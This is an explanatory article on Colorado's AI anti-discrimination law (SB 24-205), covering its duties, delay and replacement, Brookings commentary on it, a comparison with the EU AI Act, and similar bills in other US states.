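# Brookings analyses of the Colorado AI Act and its delay

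## The Colorado law and what Brookings published about it

The Colorado AI Act, formally the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It placed duties on the companies that build such systems and those that use them. The New Mexico Legislature's short briefing, *Colorado's SB24-205*, calls it the first comprehensive AI legislation in the United States. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), calls Colorado the second state, after Utah, with a major AI consumer protection law. The two descriptions are compatible because Utah's law is narrower and deals largely with disclosure.

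The Act became law on 17 May 2024, and its requirements were set to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators first delayed them to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). They then repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027, as Epstein Becker Green reported in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the original Act and no official ever enforced it, so anything written about its effect on companies or job applicants was a prediction.

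Colorado legislators took four weeks to pass the bill in 2024. The official bill record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows introduction on 10 April and final passage on 8 May, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. The bill closely follows a Connecticut bill, SB 2, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislation Policy Brief*. A companion bill set up a task force that might propose revisions, so some change was possible from the start.

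### Brookings and its publications

The Brookings Institution is a think tank in Washington, D.C. On its technology blog, *TechTank*, it describes its work as "nonpartisan research and policy strategies" for decision-makers. Its Center for Technology Innovation tracks AI bills in state legislatures, and several of the pieces below use that tracking as data. Brookings states on its publications that each one "represents the sole views of its author(s)", so the arguments about Colorado in these pieces are not institutional positions.

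Technology companies are among Brookings' funders. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Brookings (2026) listed both Amazon and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the same range. Brookings does not grant anonymity to corporations or their foundations, so the unnamed donors on its lists should not include a technology company. Gifts and grants of all kinds make up more than 80% of its yearly revenue, according to Brookings' *Donor FAQs* (2023).

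Amazon and Google both build AI systems and have an interest in how states regulate them, so their funding is worth knowing about, though it is weak evidence about any one article. The most openly argumentative of the pieces on state AI law opposed a federal ban on such laws while some industry associations were praising the move toward a single federal approach.

Brookings authors wrote about the Colorado law mostly in passing. It first came up in a January 2025 episode of the Brookings podcast TechTank. Darrell West, a senior fellow at the center, interviewed Scott Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, about a report on new state technology laws. Colorado came up next in Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model* (2025), which tested language models for bias in hiring and reviewed the laws that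 might restrain it. Three weeks later, Brookings published *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), a response to the proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

Gregory Dawson, Kevin Desouza, James Denford and Marc Barda Picavet wrote the other two items as a team. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) sorted the year's state bills by theme. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) looked for the political and economic conditions that go with a large number of bills.

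| Date | Authors or speakers | Kind of text | Space given to Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Darrell West and Scott Brennen, for Brookings | Podcast interview | Two brief mentions |
| 25 April 2025 | Wilson and Caliskan | Research article | Two sentences, on audits, consent and appeals |
| 14 May 2025 | Brookings, as publisher | Commentary | One paragraph, then a brief comparison with other states |
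| 18 August 2025 | Dawson and colleagues | Commentary | Two short passages |
| 14 January 2026 | Denford and colleagues | Research study | The state's name, once, in a list; nothing on the Act |

Two more Brookings pieces cover related subjects but don't mention Colorado. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the academics' follow-up, asked why some bills pass and others stall. The omission is more surprising in Chiraag Bains' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, which addressed its whole argument to Congress in September 2024, four months after Colorado's governor signed a law on AI discrimination.

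### What the Act covered

The law's central term was "consequential decision", which meant a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it.

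That second phrase gave the law much of its reach. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly included any prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. So a company could not avoid the law by having a human make the final decision if that person relied on the AI's score.

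The law did not count a system as high-risk if it only performed a narrow procedural task. It also excluded systems meant to detect patterns in earlier decisions, as long as they did not replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Everyday technologies such as spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and spell-checkers were excluded too, unless they were AI systems and became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

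The Act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. It listed a dozen such characteristics, including age, disability, race, sex, religion, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English, and also covered any other class that state or federal law protects. Companies could test their own systems for bias, or use a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, without it counting as discrimination.

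The words "treatment or impact" cover both intentional discrimination and neutral-looking rules that fall harder on one group without good reason. In an example of impact from Bains's Brookings article, an employer requires warehouse applicants to lift 50 pounds, which rules out more women than men. The employer defends the rule by saying that staff move heavy boxes all day, but a rejected applicant can still win by showing that most packages weigh under 25 pounds or that machines can do the lifting. Bains argues that impact matters most for AI because people rarely design screening tools to discriminate, and the tools' inner workings are hard to inspect. Colorado's definition included impact, although the word "unlawful" seems to leave the test to existing discrimination law.

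### What developers and deployers owed

The Act split responsibility between the "developer", who builds or substantially modifies a system, and the "deployer", who uses a high-risk one. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty covered only risks from the uses it intended and had contracted for.

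A developer's other duties were mostly about information. It had to give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones
- a high-level summary of the training data, and of the steps taken to check that data for bias
- the system's known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- an account of how the developer had evaluated the system, and of how people should use and monitor it.

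The developer also had to publish a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, describing the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers. The same 90-day deadline applied after a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination.

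Deployers had heavier duties than developers. They had to run a risk management program, which the attorney general would judge against a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with allowance for the deployer's size. They also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards, at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A separate annual review had to check that the system was not causing discrimination. Deployers also had to post a public statement on their websites and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

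The deployer's remaining duties were to the person affected by the decision. Beforehand, the deployer had to tell the person that an AI system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it, and describe the system in plain language. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the main reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The deployer also had to let the person correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

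The law exempted a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement if it met three conditions. The deployer must not have trained the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. An exempt deployer still had to use reasonable care and fulfill every duty to the individual.

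The law also counted insurers as compliant if they were already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms and consumer data, and banks and credit unions if their regulators examined them under equivalent or stricter AI rules. Developers and deployers could withhold trade secrets, but a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer and explain why.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. It specified no penalty amount, but a violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

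Companies had two protections in such a case. One was a rebuttable presumption that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it had met its specific duties and any rules the attorney general added. The attorney general could still bring evidence to the contrary, but complete paperwork helped the companies that had to produce it by shifting the burden to the state.

The other protection was a defense for companies that found their own violations through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and fixed them. To use it, a company also had to follow the NIST framework together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an accepted equivalent, and had to prove that it met these conditions.

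Individuals could not sue under the Act, but they kept their existing rights. Neither of the Act's protections for defendants applied to private lawsuits under other laws. Bains wanted Congress to let victims of AI discrimination sue, arguing that there are too many discriminatory acts for agencies to pursue alone. The same objection applies to the Colorado Act, which relied on one office for enforcement.

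### A hiring example

Suppose a Colorado company with 200 employees buys a tool that ranks job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications out of 300 and picks five people to interview. Employment is one of the eight listed areas, and the AI-generated ranking helps determine who gets an interview, so the tool is high-risk even though a person chose the five. The vendor is the developer, the employer is the deployer, and every applicant who lives in Colorado is a consumer with rights under the Act.

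The vendor would have had to give the employer the documentation described above, in enough detail for the employer to write its impact assessment. If the vendor knew that the tool handled resumes with career gaps badly and that this could disadvantage women, it would have had to disclose that. It would also have had to list this type of tool in its public statement.

At 200 employees, the company is well over the small-deployer limit, so it would have needed the program, the yearly assessment and review, and the website statement. Before the tool ranked applicants, the Act would have required the company only to notify them. Wilson and Caliskan list Colorado among the places where employers must obtain an applicant's consent, which is a mistake if they mean this law. Their description of Colorado as mandating audits of hiring systems could also mislead, because the employer could do the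 assessment and review itself, without an independent auditor.

An applicant whom the tool ranked 240th and the company rejected could expect a statement of the main reasons, including the part the ranking had played and the data behind it. If the statement showed that the software had misread her twelve years of experience as two, she could have the error corrected. She could also appeal and have a person review her application, since a recruiter could read her resume. The Act did not entitle her to the job or to see the vendor's trade secrets.

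The annual review should reveal wider patterns, and Wilson and Caliskan's experiment suggests what one might look like. They put different names on the same resumes, had three language models score how closely each resume matched a job description, and checked whose names filled the top tenth. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of their tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. The experiment was a simulation using openly available models, so these figures don't estimate how commercial hiring products behave. An employer that found a similar gap in its own rankings, and concluded that it amounted to unlawful discrimination, would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. If it also sent the vendor a credible report, the vendor would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other known customer.

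If the company had 40 employees instead of 200 and used an off-the-shelf tool as the vendor intended, it could have skipped the review that would catch such a gap. The rejected applicant would still have had her explanation, correction and appeal. At either company, if she believed the tool had ranked her lower because of her race or sex, she could complain to the attorney general or sue under ordinary employment discrimination law. In that lawsuit, the employer's complete file under the Act would not have given it a presumption of reasonable care.

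## How Brookings authors described the law and compared it with the EU AI Act

Two Brookings commentaries from 2025 each describe the Colorado AI Act's requirements in a few sentences. Both are mostly accurate, but they omit the limits that reduced the law's burden and much of the paperwork it required, so neither helps much in judging how strict it was. Only the earlier commentary compares the law with the European Union's AI Act, in a single phrase that fits the Colorado law's structure better than its content.

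### The two descriptions

In the commentary Brookings published on 14 May 2025, the authors call the Act "reminiscent of the EU's AI Act" and explain the Colorado law's scope by quoting its definition of a high-risk system. They list all eight decision areas correctly and name reducing algorithmic discrimination as one of the law's primary goals.

They add a comma that changes the meaning when they quote the law's definition of a consequential decision as one with "a material, legal, or similarly significant effect". The statute has no comma after "material", so an effect had to be material and also either legal or similarly significant. With the comma, any material effect would be enough, and the law would reach further. The Future of Privacy Forum's brief on the law, *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), has the same comma.

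The August commentary is more specific about duties. Dawson and colleagues write that the Act imposed a duty of care, required companies to identify AI as a "substantial factor" in a decision, mandated transparency and accountability, and affirmed a consumer's right to an explanation. Each of these has a basis in the statute, but the right to an explanation applied only when the decision went against the consumer. A successful loan applicant, for example, could not demand to know how the software had scored her.

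Rice and colleagues contrast Colorado's "duty of care" with bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. A company violates a prohibition if its tool discriminates, but it violated Colorado's duty only if it had also failed to take reasonable precautions. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to judge whether precautions were reasonable by the circumstances and by industry standards.

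The term "accountability" is much less informative. The closest requirements in the statute are the impact assessment, the annual review and the reports to the attorney general, which neither commentary mentions. For a deployer with 200 employees, these would have been a large part of the work of complying.

### What the omissions hide

Neither commentary mentions the presumption of reasonable care, the small-deployer exemption or the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the law, all of which made the Act less burdensome than its list of duties suggests.

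"Reasonable care" is an open-ended standard, so a company cannot tell from the duty alone how much testing is enough. The presumption gave companies a list of steps to complete.

The exemption let a dental practice with 12 staff skip most of the paperwork required of a hospital chain, if the practice met the conditions. It applied only to deployers, so a software company of the same size did not qualify.

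Because only one office could enforce the law, the number of cases would depend on that office's budget and priorities. The May commentary surprisingly omits this point, although it has a whole section on the growing role of state attorneys general in AI oversight. That section covers Texas, California and New Jersey, but not Colorado, the one state whose attorney general has sole charge of enforcing a comprehensive AI law.

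The May analysis makes one significant judgment, that other states' approaches are "varying and/or less aggressive" than Colorado's. This may well be right, but the analysis's description gives readers little to check it against.

### Too weak or too burdensome

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the Act too weak. After the Act was delayed to June 2026, EFF called it "a solid foundation" and opposed any further delay, but urged Colorado to let individuals sue. Like Bains, it argued that agencies cannot pursue every violation alone, and it added that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them. It cited biometric privacy rights, which are similar on paper in Illinois and Texas, but EFF says people in Illinois benefit far more because they can sue violators. Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, told the IAPP, an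 association of privacy professionals, in May 2024 that the law's enforcement was on the less strict side because it allowed no private lawsuits.

EFF also objected to the presumption of reasonable care, fearing it would make discrimination harder for a person to prove. The statute rules this out because the presumption applies only in cases that the attorney general brings. The better objection is that the presumption weakened those cases, and only the attorney general could sue under the Act.

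The libertarian Reason Foundation took the opposite view in *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, a commentary from soon after the governor signed the bill. It predicted that the law would deter investment in AI and slow decisions about jobs and housing. Some of its reasons are stronger than others.

One claim was that the text gives no guidance on how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. That is wrong as stated, because the Act defines "substantial factor", but the definition leaves doubt about borderline cases. The foundation's example is a tool that filters out incomplete job applications. Colorado's exclusion for a "narrow procedural task" might cover it, but the Act doesn't define that phrase, so an employer could not be sure.

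The foundation also objected that the Act counted discriminatory impact without proof of intent, which it called a departure from most Colorado discrimination cases. Governor Jared Polis shared this concern and asked legislators to reexamine the issue before the law took effect. Rice and colleagues suggest that the sponsor may have wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding it. Either way, a company that used reasonable care would not have violated the Act just because of a statistical gap between groups.

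The foundation misread the statute on two other points. It wrote that the reporting rules exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees, but small developers had no exemption and small deployers had only a partial one. It also wrote that the law made companies prove their compliance in any enforcement action. The Act put the burden of proof on a company that claimed an exemption or the defense for violations it had found and fixed, but the attorney general still had to prove the violation first.

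The foundation's economic evidence is weak. The foundation cites productivity gains among employees who use AI to assist in their work, including customer service staff, but we can learn little from these gains about software that screens applicants or tenants. The foundation also observes that nobody had documented AI discrimination in Colorado. This proves little, because people have no reason to complain about software if they don't know it assessed them, and they would have learned this from the Act's notices.

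EFF's main complaint and the foundation's can both be right, because a law can require a lot of paperwork from careful companies and still provide few ways to catch careless ones.

### Where the EU comparison holds

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, as Colorado's law did. It also splits responsibility between the company that builds a system (the "provider") and the deployer that uses it.

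Some of the wording in the two laws is nearly identical. Both exclude a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", and both exclude one that detects patterns in past decisions, with almost the same condition about human review. The EU Act describes risk management as an iterative process over a system's life cycle, "requiring regular systematic review and updating", and Colorado's version ends with "requiring regular, systematic review and updates". Whoever drafted the American text almost certainly had the European one at hand, and may have been in Connecticut, since Colorado's bill followed a Connecticut one. The May commentary's phrase therefore had more support than the commentary gave for it.

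Leipzig went further and told the IAPP that nothing in the Colorado law was "really substantially different" from other broad AI frameworks around the world. That overstates the law's similarity to the EU Act, at least.

### Where it fails

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* sets out the EU Act's four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned uses, and the second covers high-risk systems. The third covers systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, which carry transparency duties. The fourth covers everything else and carries no new duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build many other products.

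Colorado's law included the EU AI Act's high-risk level and a small part of its transparency level. Companies had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, even one that was not high-risk, unless this was obvious. Neither Brookings commentary mentions this rule. Colorado's law banned no uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

The EU bans practices such as social scoring, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A Colorado employer that met the high-risk duties could have used emotion-reading software to help decide promotions, which is illegal in the EU.

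The EU Act classifies AI as high-risk if it has one of the listed uses in eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. Colorado based the classification on how the decision affected the person. This made its law narrower overall but sometimes broader within an area. For example, it covered every kind of insurance, while the EU list covers life and health insurance. The EU Act also counts AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, whereas Colorado exempted AI systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved.

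Both laws split duties between the builder of an AI system (the "provider" in the EU law) and its user (the "deployer"), but the EU puts most of them on the provider. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, write the technical documentation and register the system in a public database. The deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign a trained person to oversee it and inform the people affected. Colorado gave its heavier duties to deployers. It took the EU's sentence about the provider's duty to manage risks and applied it to the deployer.

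The same shift appears in the rules on impact assessments. The European Commission's *Article 27*, the EU Act's provision on fundamental rights assessments, applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool, although that employer may need a separate assessment under data protection law. Colorado's law would have required the same employer to complete an impact assessment every year unless it qualified for the small-deployer exemption.

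An EU provider must test a high-risk system and put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. An independent body must do the assessment for some systems, and a substantial modification requires a new one. The Colorado Act had no such requirement. A developer had to describe how it had evaluated its system, but the system did not have to pass a test. The attorney general could demand the developer's documents later but had no role in approving products. Rice and colleagues note that the Act also let deployers choose how to measure bias, and that some civil society groups feared this would allow deployers to declare their own systems fair.

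The EU Act aims to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or endanger health or safety. Colorado's duty of care covered only discrimination. Suppose a hospital used software without federal approval that wrongly denied treatment to patients of every group at the same rate. The EU's accuracy requirements would apply to that software. In Colorado, the patients would have had rights to an explanation, correction and appeal, but the hospital would not have breached its duty of care.

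The Colorado law required deployers to provide an explanation with every adverse decision, while the EU AI Act requires one only if the affected person asks for it.

Colorado's law had one enforcer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that responsibility for the EU's bans is spread across national authorities, and that none had announced any action a year after the bans took effect in February 2025.

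The EU's maximum fines are far larger than Colorado's. *Article 99 Penalties* sets a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover for a banned practice. Springlex's copy of the article lists a limit of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. Colorado's maximum was $20,000 per violation, so the total depended on how a court counted violations. If each rejected applicant counted as a separate violation, 750 rejections would have brought the maximum to $15 million.

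### The EU's own postponement

When the Brookings commentaries appeared in 2025, neither law's duties for high-risk AI systems had taken effect. Rice and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that Colorado's start date came before the EU's, so its law might become the first comprehensive AI law in force anywhere, but both dates later changed.

The EU changed its timetable through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment dated 8 July 2026. Its official text mainly attributes the change to delays in the technical standards that companies need for compliance and in the national systems for supervising and assessing products. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

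The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. This group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so it overlaps most with what Colorado wanted to regulate.

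The same amendment widened the gap between the two laws on banned uses. It added bans on AI systems that generate two kinds of material: non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their start date as 2 December 2026. As of early December 2026, the EU is enforcing bans that Colorado never had, and no company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties that the two laws shared.

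## Whether other states followed Colorado

Legislators in many states introduced bills resembling the Colorado AI Act, but by the summer of 2026 no other state had enacted one. Some laws passed elsewhere used terms from the Act, but they usually imposed much lighter duties.

### Brennen's forecast

On the Brookings podcast in January 2025, Scott Brennen described Colorado as an exception. He said states had enacted more than a hundred AI bills in 2024, and that those outside Colorado dealt with single issues, such as labels on political ads, intimate deepfakes, or task forces on government use of AI. He expected legislators in states such as Texas to introduce comprehensive bills like Colorado's, but he did not predict that any would pass.

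Brennen also gave an example of a state bill that did become a model, Washington State's privacy act. Washington never passed it, but about 18 other states adopted versions with similar definitions and consumer rights. Large technology companies championed the bill, and he thought they were fairly happy with it, partly because it did not let individuals sue.

The Colorado AI Act didn't let individuals sue either, but it won no comparable support from industry. *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), describes how companies and free-market advocates opposed broad frameworks like Colorado's, warning that such laws could stifle innovation and hurt US competitiveness.

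### The 2025 bills

Dawson and colleagues counted the AI bills of the 2025 legislative sessions, using the Brookings tracker as it stood on 27 June. They found 260 measures, of which 22 had passed. Their figures by topic give the following pass rates:

| Topic | Introduced | Signed | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Elections | 33 | 0 | 0% |
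| Generative AI transparency | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 29 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Government use | 22 | 4 | 18.2% |
| Employment | 13 | 6 | 46.2% |
| Health | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |
| All measures, including other topics | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |

High-risk bills became law at a slightly lower rate than average, but one more signature would have put them above it. Some bills were also still pending in June.

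The 46% figure for employment is not good evidence that states were passing laws on hiring software. Dawson and colleagues name none of the six signed laws, and the Illinois and Pennsylvania bills they describe had not passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025), which lists laws enacted as of July, has only one under employment, and it concerns automated employment decisions in New York's government. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) describes states as slow to enact laws on private employers' use of AI. The Brookings category may include something broader, such as worker training.

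Dawson and colleagues write that most of the high-risk bills were modeled on Colorado's, with close copies in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland. The Georgia, Iowa and Maryland bills died in committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee when they wrote. A bill that never leaves committee is evidence that at least one legislator found Colorado's text useful, but not much evidence of wider support. In Gluck and colleagues' separate count, 19 bills on high-risk AI or automated decisions never moved past introduction, and five went further.

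### The two signed laws

The two signed high-risk laws in the Brookings count are probably Utah's SB 226 and Connecticut's SB 1295, although Dawson and colleagues do not identify them. In a supplement to their report, Gluck and colleagues list 11 signed laws that directly affect industry, and they class only the Utah and Connecticut laws under high-risk AI or automated decisions. Arkansas and Kentucky also passed laws in this area, but those laws cover government agencies, and the Brookings count puts such laws in a separate category.

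Neither law copies Colorado's. Utah's SB 226 uses Colorado's term "high-risk" to narrow the disclosure duty in an existing law on generative AI. Companies must disclose their use of AI only in high-risk interactions, meaning those a consumer might rely on for significant decisions, such as financial, legal or medical ones.

Connecticut's SB 1295 comes closer to the Colorado Act. It amended the state's data privacy law to require an impact assessment for automated decision-making and to give people rights to access and review decisions. If the decision concerns housing, they can also correct the data. But privacy rules already covered automated decisions before Colorado passed its Act, so the resemblance may come more from those earlier rules.

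Colorado had more influence on definitions. Gluck and colleagues trace its focus on "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in five laws enacted in 2025: Utah's SB 226, Montana's SB 212, and laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. The Montana law mostly protects AI from regulation. It creates a "right to compute", which bars the state from generally restricting AI without a compelling government interest. It also applies Colorado's terms to AI in critical infrastructure and requires a risk management policy, but a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

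### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's. Its HB 2094 was the only standalone bill on private companies' high-risk AI to pass a legislature in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management program, complete impact assessments, and offer an explanation and appeal to anyone who received an adverse decision. IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* gives the bill's planned start date as 1 July 2026, one day after the Colorado Act's delayed start date.

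Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the state's AI bill. A May 2025 Brookings commentary attributes the veto to concern that the bill would dampen innovation, and adds that it placed fewer restrictions on developers than Colorado's law did. The commentary cites this veto and Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill as evidence that broad AI laws are hard to pass. The California bill is a weak parallel, because it dealt with the safety of the most advanced AI models and not with decisions about individuals. Both bills passed the legislature and were stopped by the governor, whereas Colorado's governor signed his state's bill despite reservations.

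In 2026, Virginia tried a much smaller measure, HB 797, which directs a legislative commission to study whether independent organizations could check AI systems against best-practice standards, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Several other Virginia bills stalled that year, including one on the use of AI to evaluate insurance claims. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) links the stalled bills to a presidential order that put more than $800 million of the state's broadband money at risk.

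Brennen correctly predicted that a Texas legislator would propose a similar bill. Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced a broad bill on high-risk systems in late 2024, then replaced it in March 2025 with a version that the May commentary describes as focused on government agencies. That version became HB 149, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act.

The enacted Texas law is broader than the commentary's description suggests, because it also creates liability for some unlawful uses of AI, including intentional discrimination. Colorado's definition covered discriminatory impact as well. If a Texas employer's screening tool unintentionally rejected far more women than men, a ban on intentional discrimination would not apply to the employer, although other employment law might.

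Texas also gave companies two protections much like Colorado's: a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and a defense for those that fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework. In Colorado, a company would have had to complete a long list of duties to get the presumption. The Texas law requires much less of private companies.

Colorado's 2024 bill itself followed a Connecticut one, which complicates the idea of Colorado as the model. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate passed a new bill, SB 2, after narrowing it from a broad framework for high-risk AI to a bill mostly about transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that the bill still failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, again over concerns about innovation.

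### What the January 2026 study can explain

Denford and colleagues tried to explain why some states introduce more AI bills than others. They sorted 385 bills into three themes: protection of the individual, transparency in information, and responsible governance. They compared each state's activity with its population's age, income per person, poverty, governor's party and the party its voters favor.

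Their method, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), identifies combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. For example, it tests whether high income together with a Democratic governor goes with many bills, whereas a standard regression would estimate the average effect of income with the other factors held constant. QCA also allows different combinations to lead to the same result. Its "coverage" score measures how much of the outcome a combination accounts for.

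They found two combinations behind high numbers of governance bills, each with moderate coverage. One was high income with high poverty, as in Colorado, Illinois, New York and Washington. The other was high income with a Democratic governor, as in California and Virginia. From these and their other results, they conclude that states need both the capacity and the political will to legislate.

Colorado's result supports only the capacity half of this explanation. High income may indicate capacity, but neither income nor poverty measures political will, so the combination of conditions that describes Colorado doesn't include a political one. At one point the paper also describes states as acting when "either" capacity or motivation is strong enough, which contradicts the theory that they need both.

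The study's outcome measure is a bigger problem. It defines low activity as the absence of AI legislation, yet every state in the data had introduced at least one bill, so the comparison must be between states with more bills and states with fewer. The number of bills introduced is also a poor guide to what becomes law. According to PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025), which reports state totals from the August count, New York had introduced 36 bills and passed two, while Texas had passed four of its 15. Montana fits all three of the study's descriptions of a low-activity state, yet it enacted SB 212 and a law on government use of AI in 2025. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the bills in Gluck and colleagues' count but about 41% of those enacted.

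In their March 2026 follow-up, Denford and colleagues report that states had passed 44 of 114 governance bills (38.6%) by 20 October 2025, the highest rate of the three themes. That is twice the 22 laws of all kinds in the June count. California's late signings may explain some of the increase, and the team may have counted more broadly.

The high rate is weak evidence about laws like Colorado's. Denford and colleagues suspect that the bills behind it were mostly "standard institution-building proposals", which attract little ideological resistance. That description would fit a bill to set up an AI task force, but not one that imposes a duty of care on every employer that uses screening software. Neither study follows a law after it passes, so both would count the Colorado AI Act as a success if it were in their data, even though it never took effect.

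The January study's total of 385 bills almost certainly excludes the Colorado AI Act, which Colorado passed in May 2024. The study gives its period as January 2023 to October 2025, but its methods section and the source notes under its diagrams refer only to the 2025 sessions. The May commentary puts the number of state AI bills at nearly 700 in 2024 alone, so 385 cannot be the total for almost three years, even allowing for different ways of counting. Colorado's place among the active states therefore rests on other bills. These could include the August 2025 bill that delayed the Act, in which case the postponement would have added to Colorado's score for governance.

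Virginia's place in the results is also doubtful, because the study describes it as having a Republican governor when explaining transparency bills but a Democratic one when explaining governance bills. Youngkin, a Republican, was governor throughout 2025. Virginia and California are the text's only examples of the Democratic-governor path to governance bills. The study's broad pattern, of wealthier and more Democratic states introducing more bills, could hold despite this error, but its account of which states regulate high-risk AI, and why, is much less secure.

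### The turn to disclosure in 2026

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a general move in 2026 from requiring companies to check their tools for bias to requiring them to tell people about the tools. Colorado fits this pattern, since its replacement law drops the 2024 Act's assessments and relies mainly on notices and explanations. "Audit" is a loose word for those assessments, because the Act let deployers do them themselves.

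Connecticut made a similar choice about two weeks later, but only for employment. Its SB 5 requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they use an automated tool, what decision it is used for, and which personal data it uses and how. It requires no bias audit or risk assessment. It also covers fewer tools than Colorado's 2024 Act did, because a tool must "meaningfully alter" the outcome, while Colorado's Act required only that the tool be capable of altering it.

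Connecticut still gives employers a reason to test automated tools for bias. Using such a tool is no defense to a discrimination claim, but a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Failing to test a resume screener would not violate SB 5, but the employer would have less evidence to offer if a rejected applicant sued for discrimination.

California fits the trend only partly. Its civil rights rules let employers use evidence of audits to defend themselves, and some lawyers told Bloomberg Government that this was a "backdoor mandate". Its privacy agency goes further and requires businesses to assess risks before using AI in hiring, according to MultiState. A law New York City passed in 2021 requires audits of hiring tools, but compliance has been low and no other jurisdiction has copied it.

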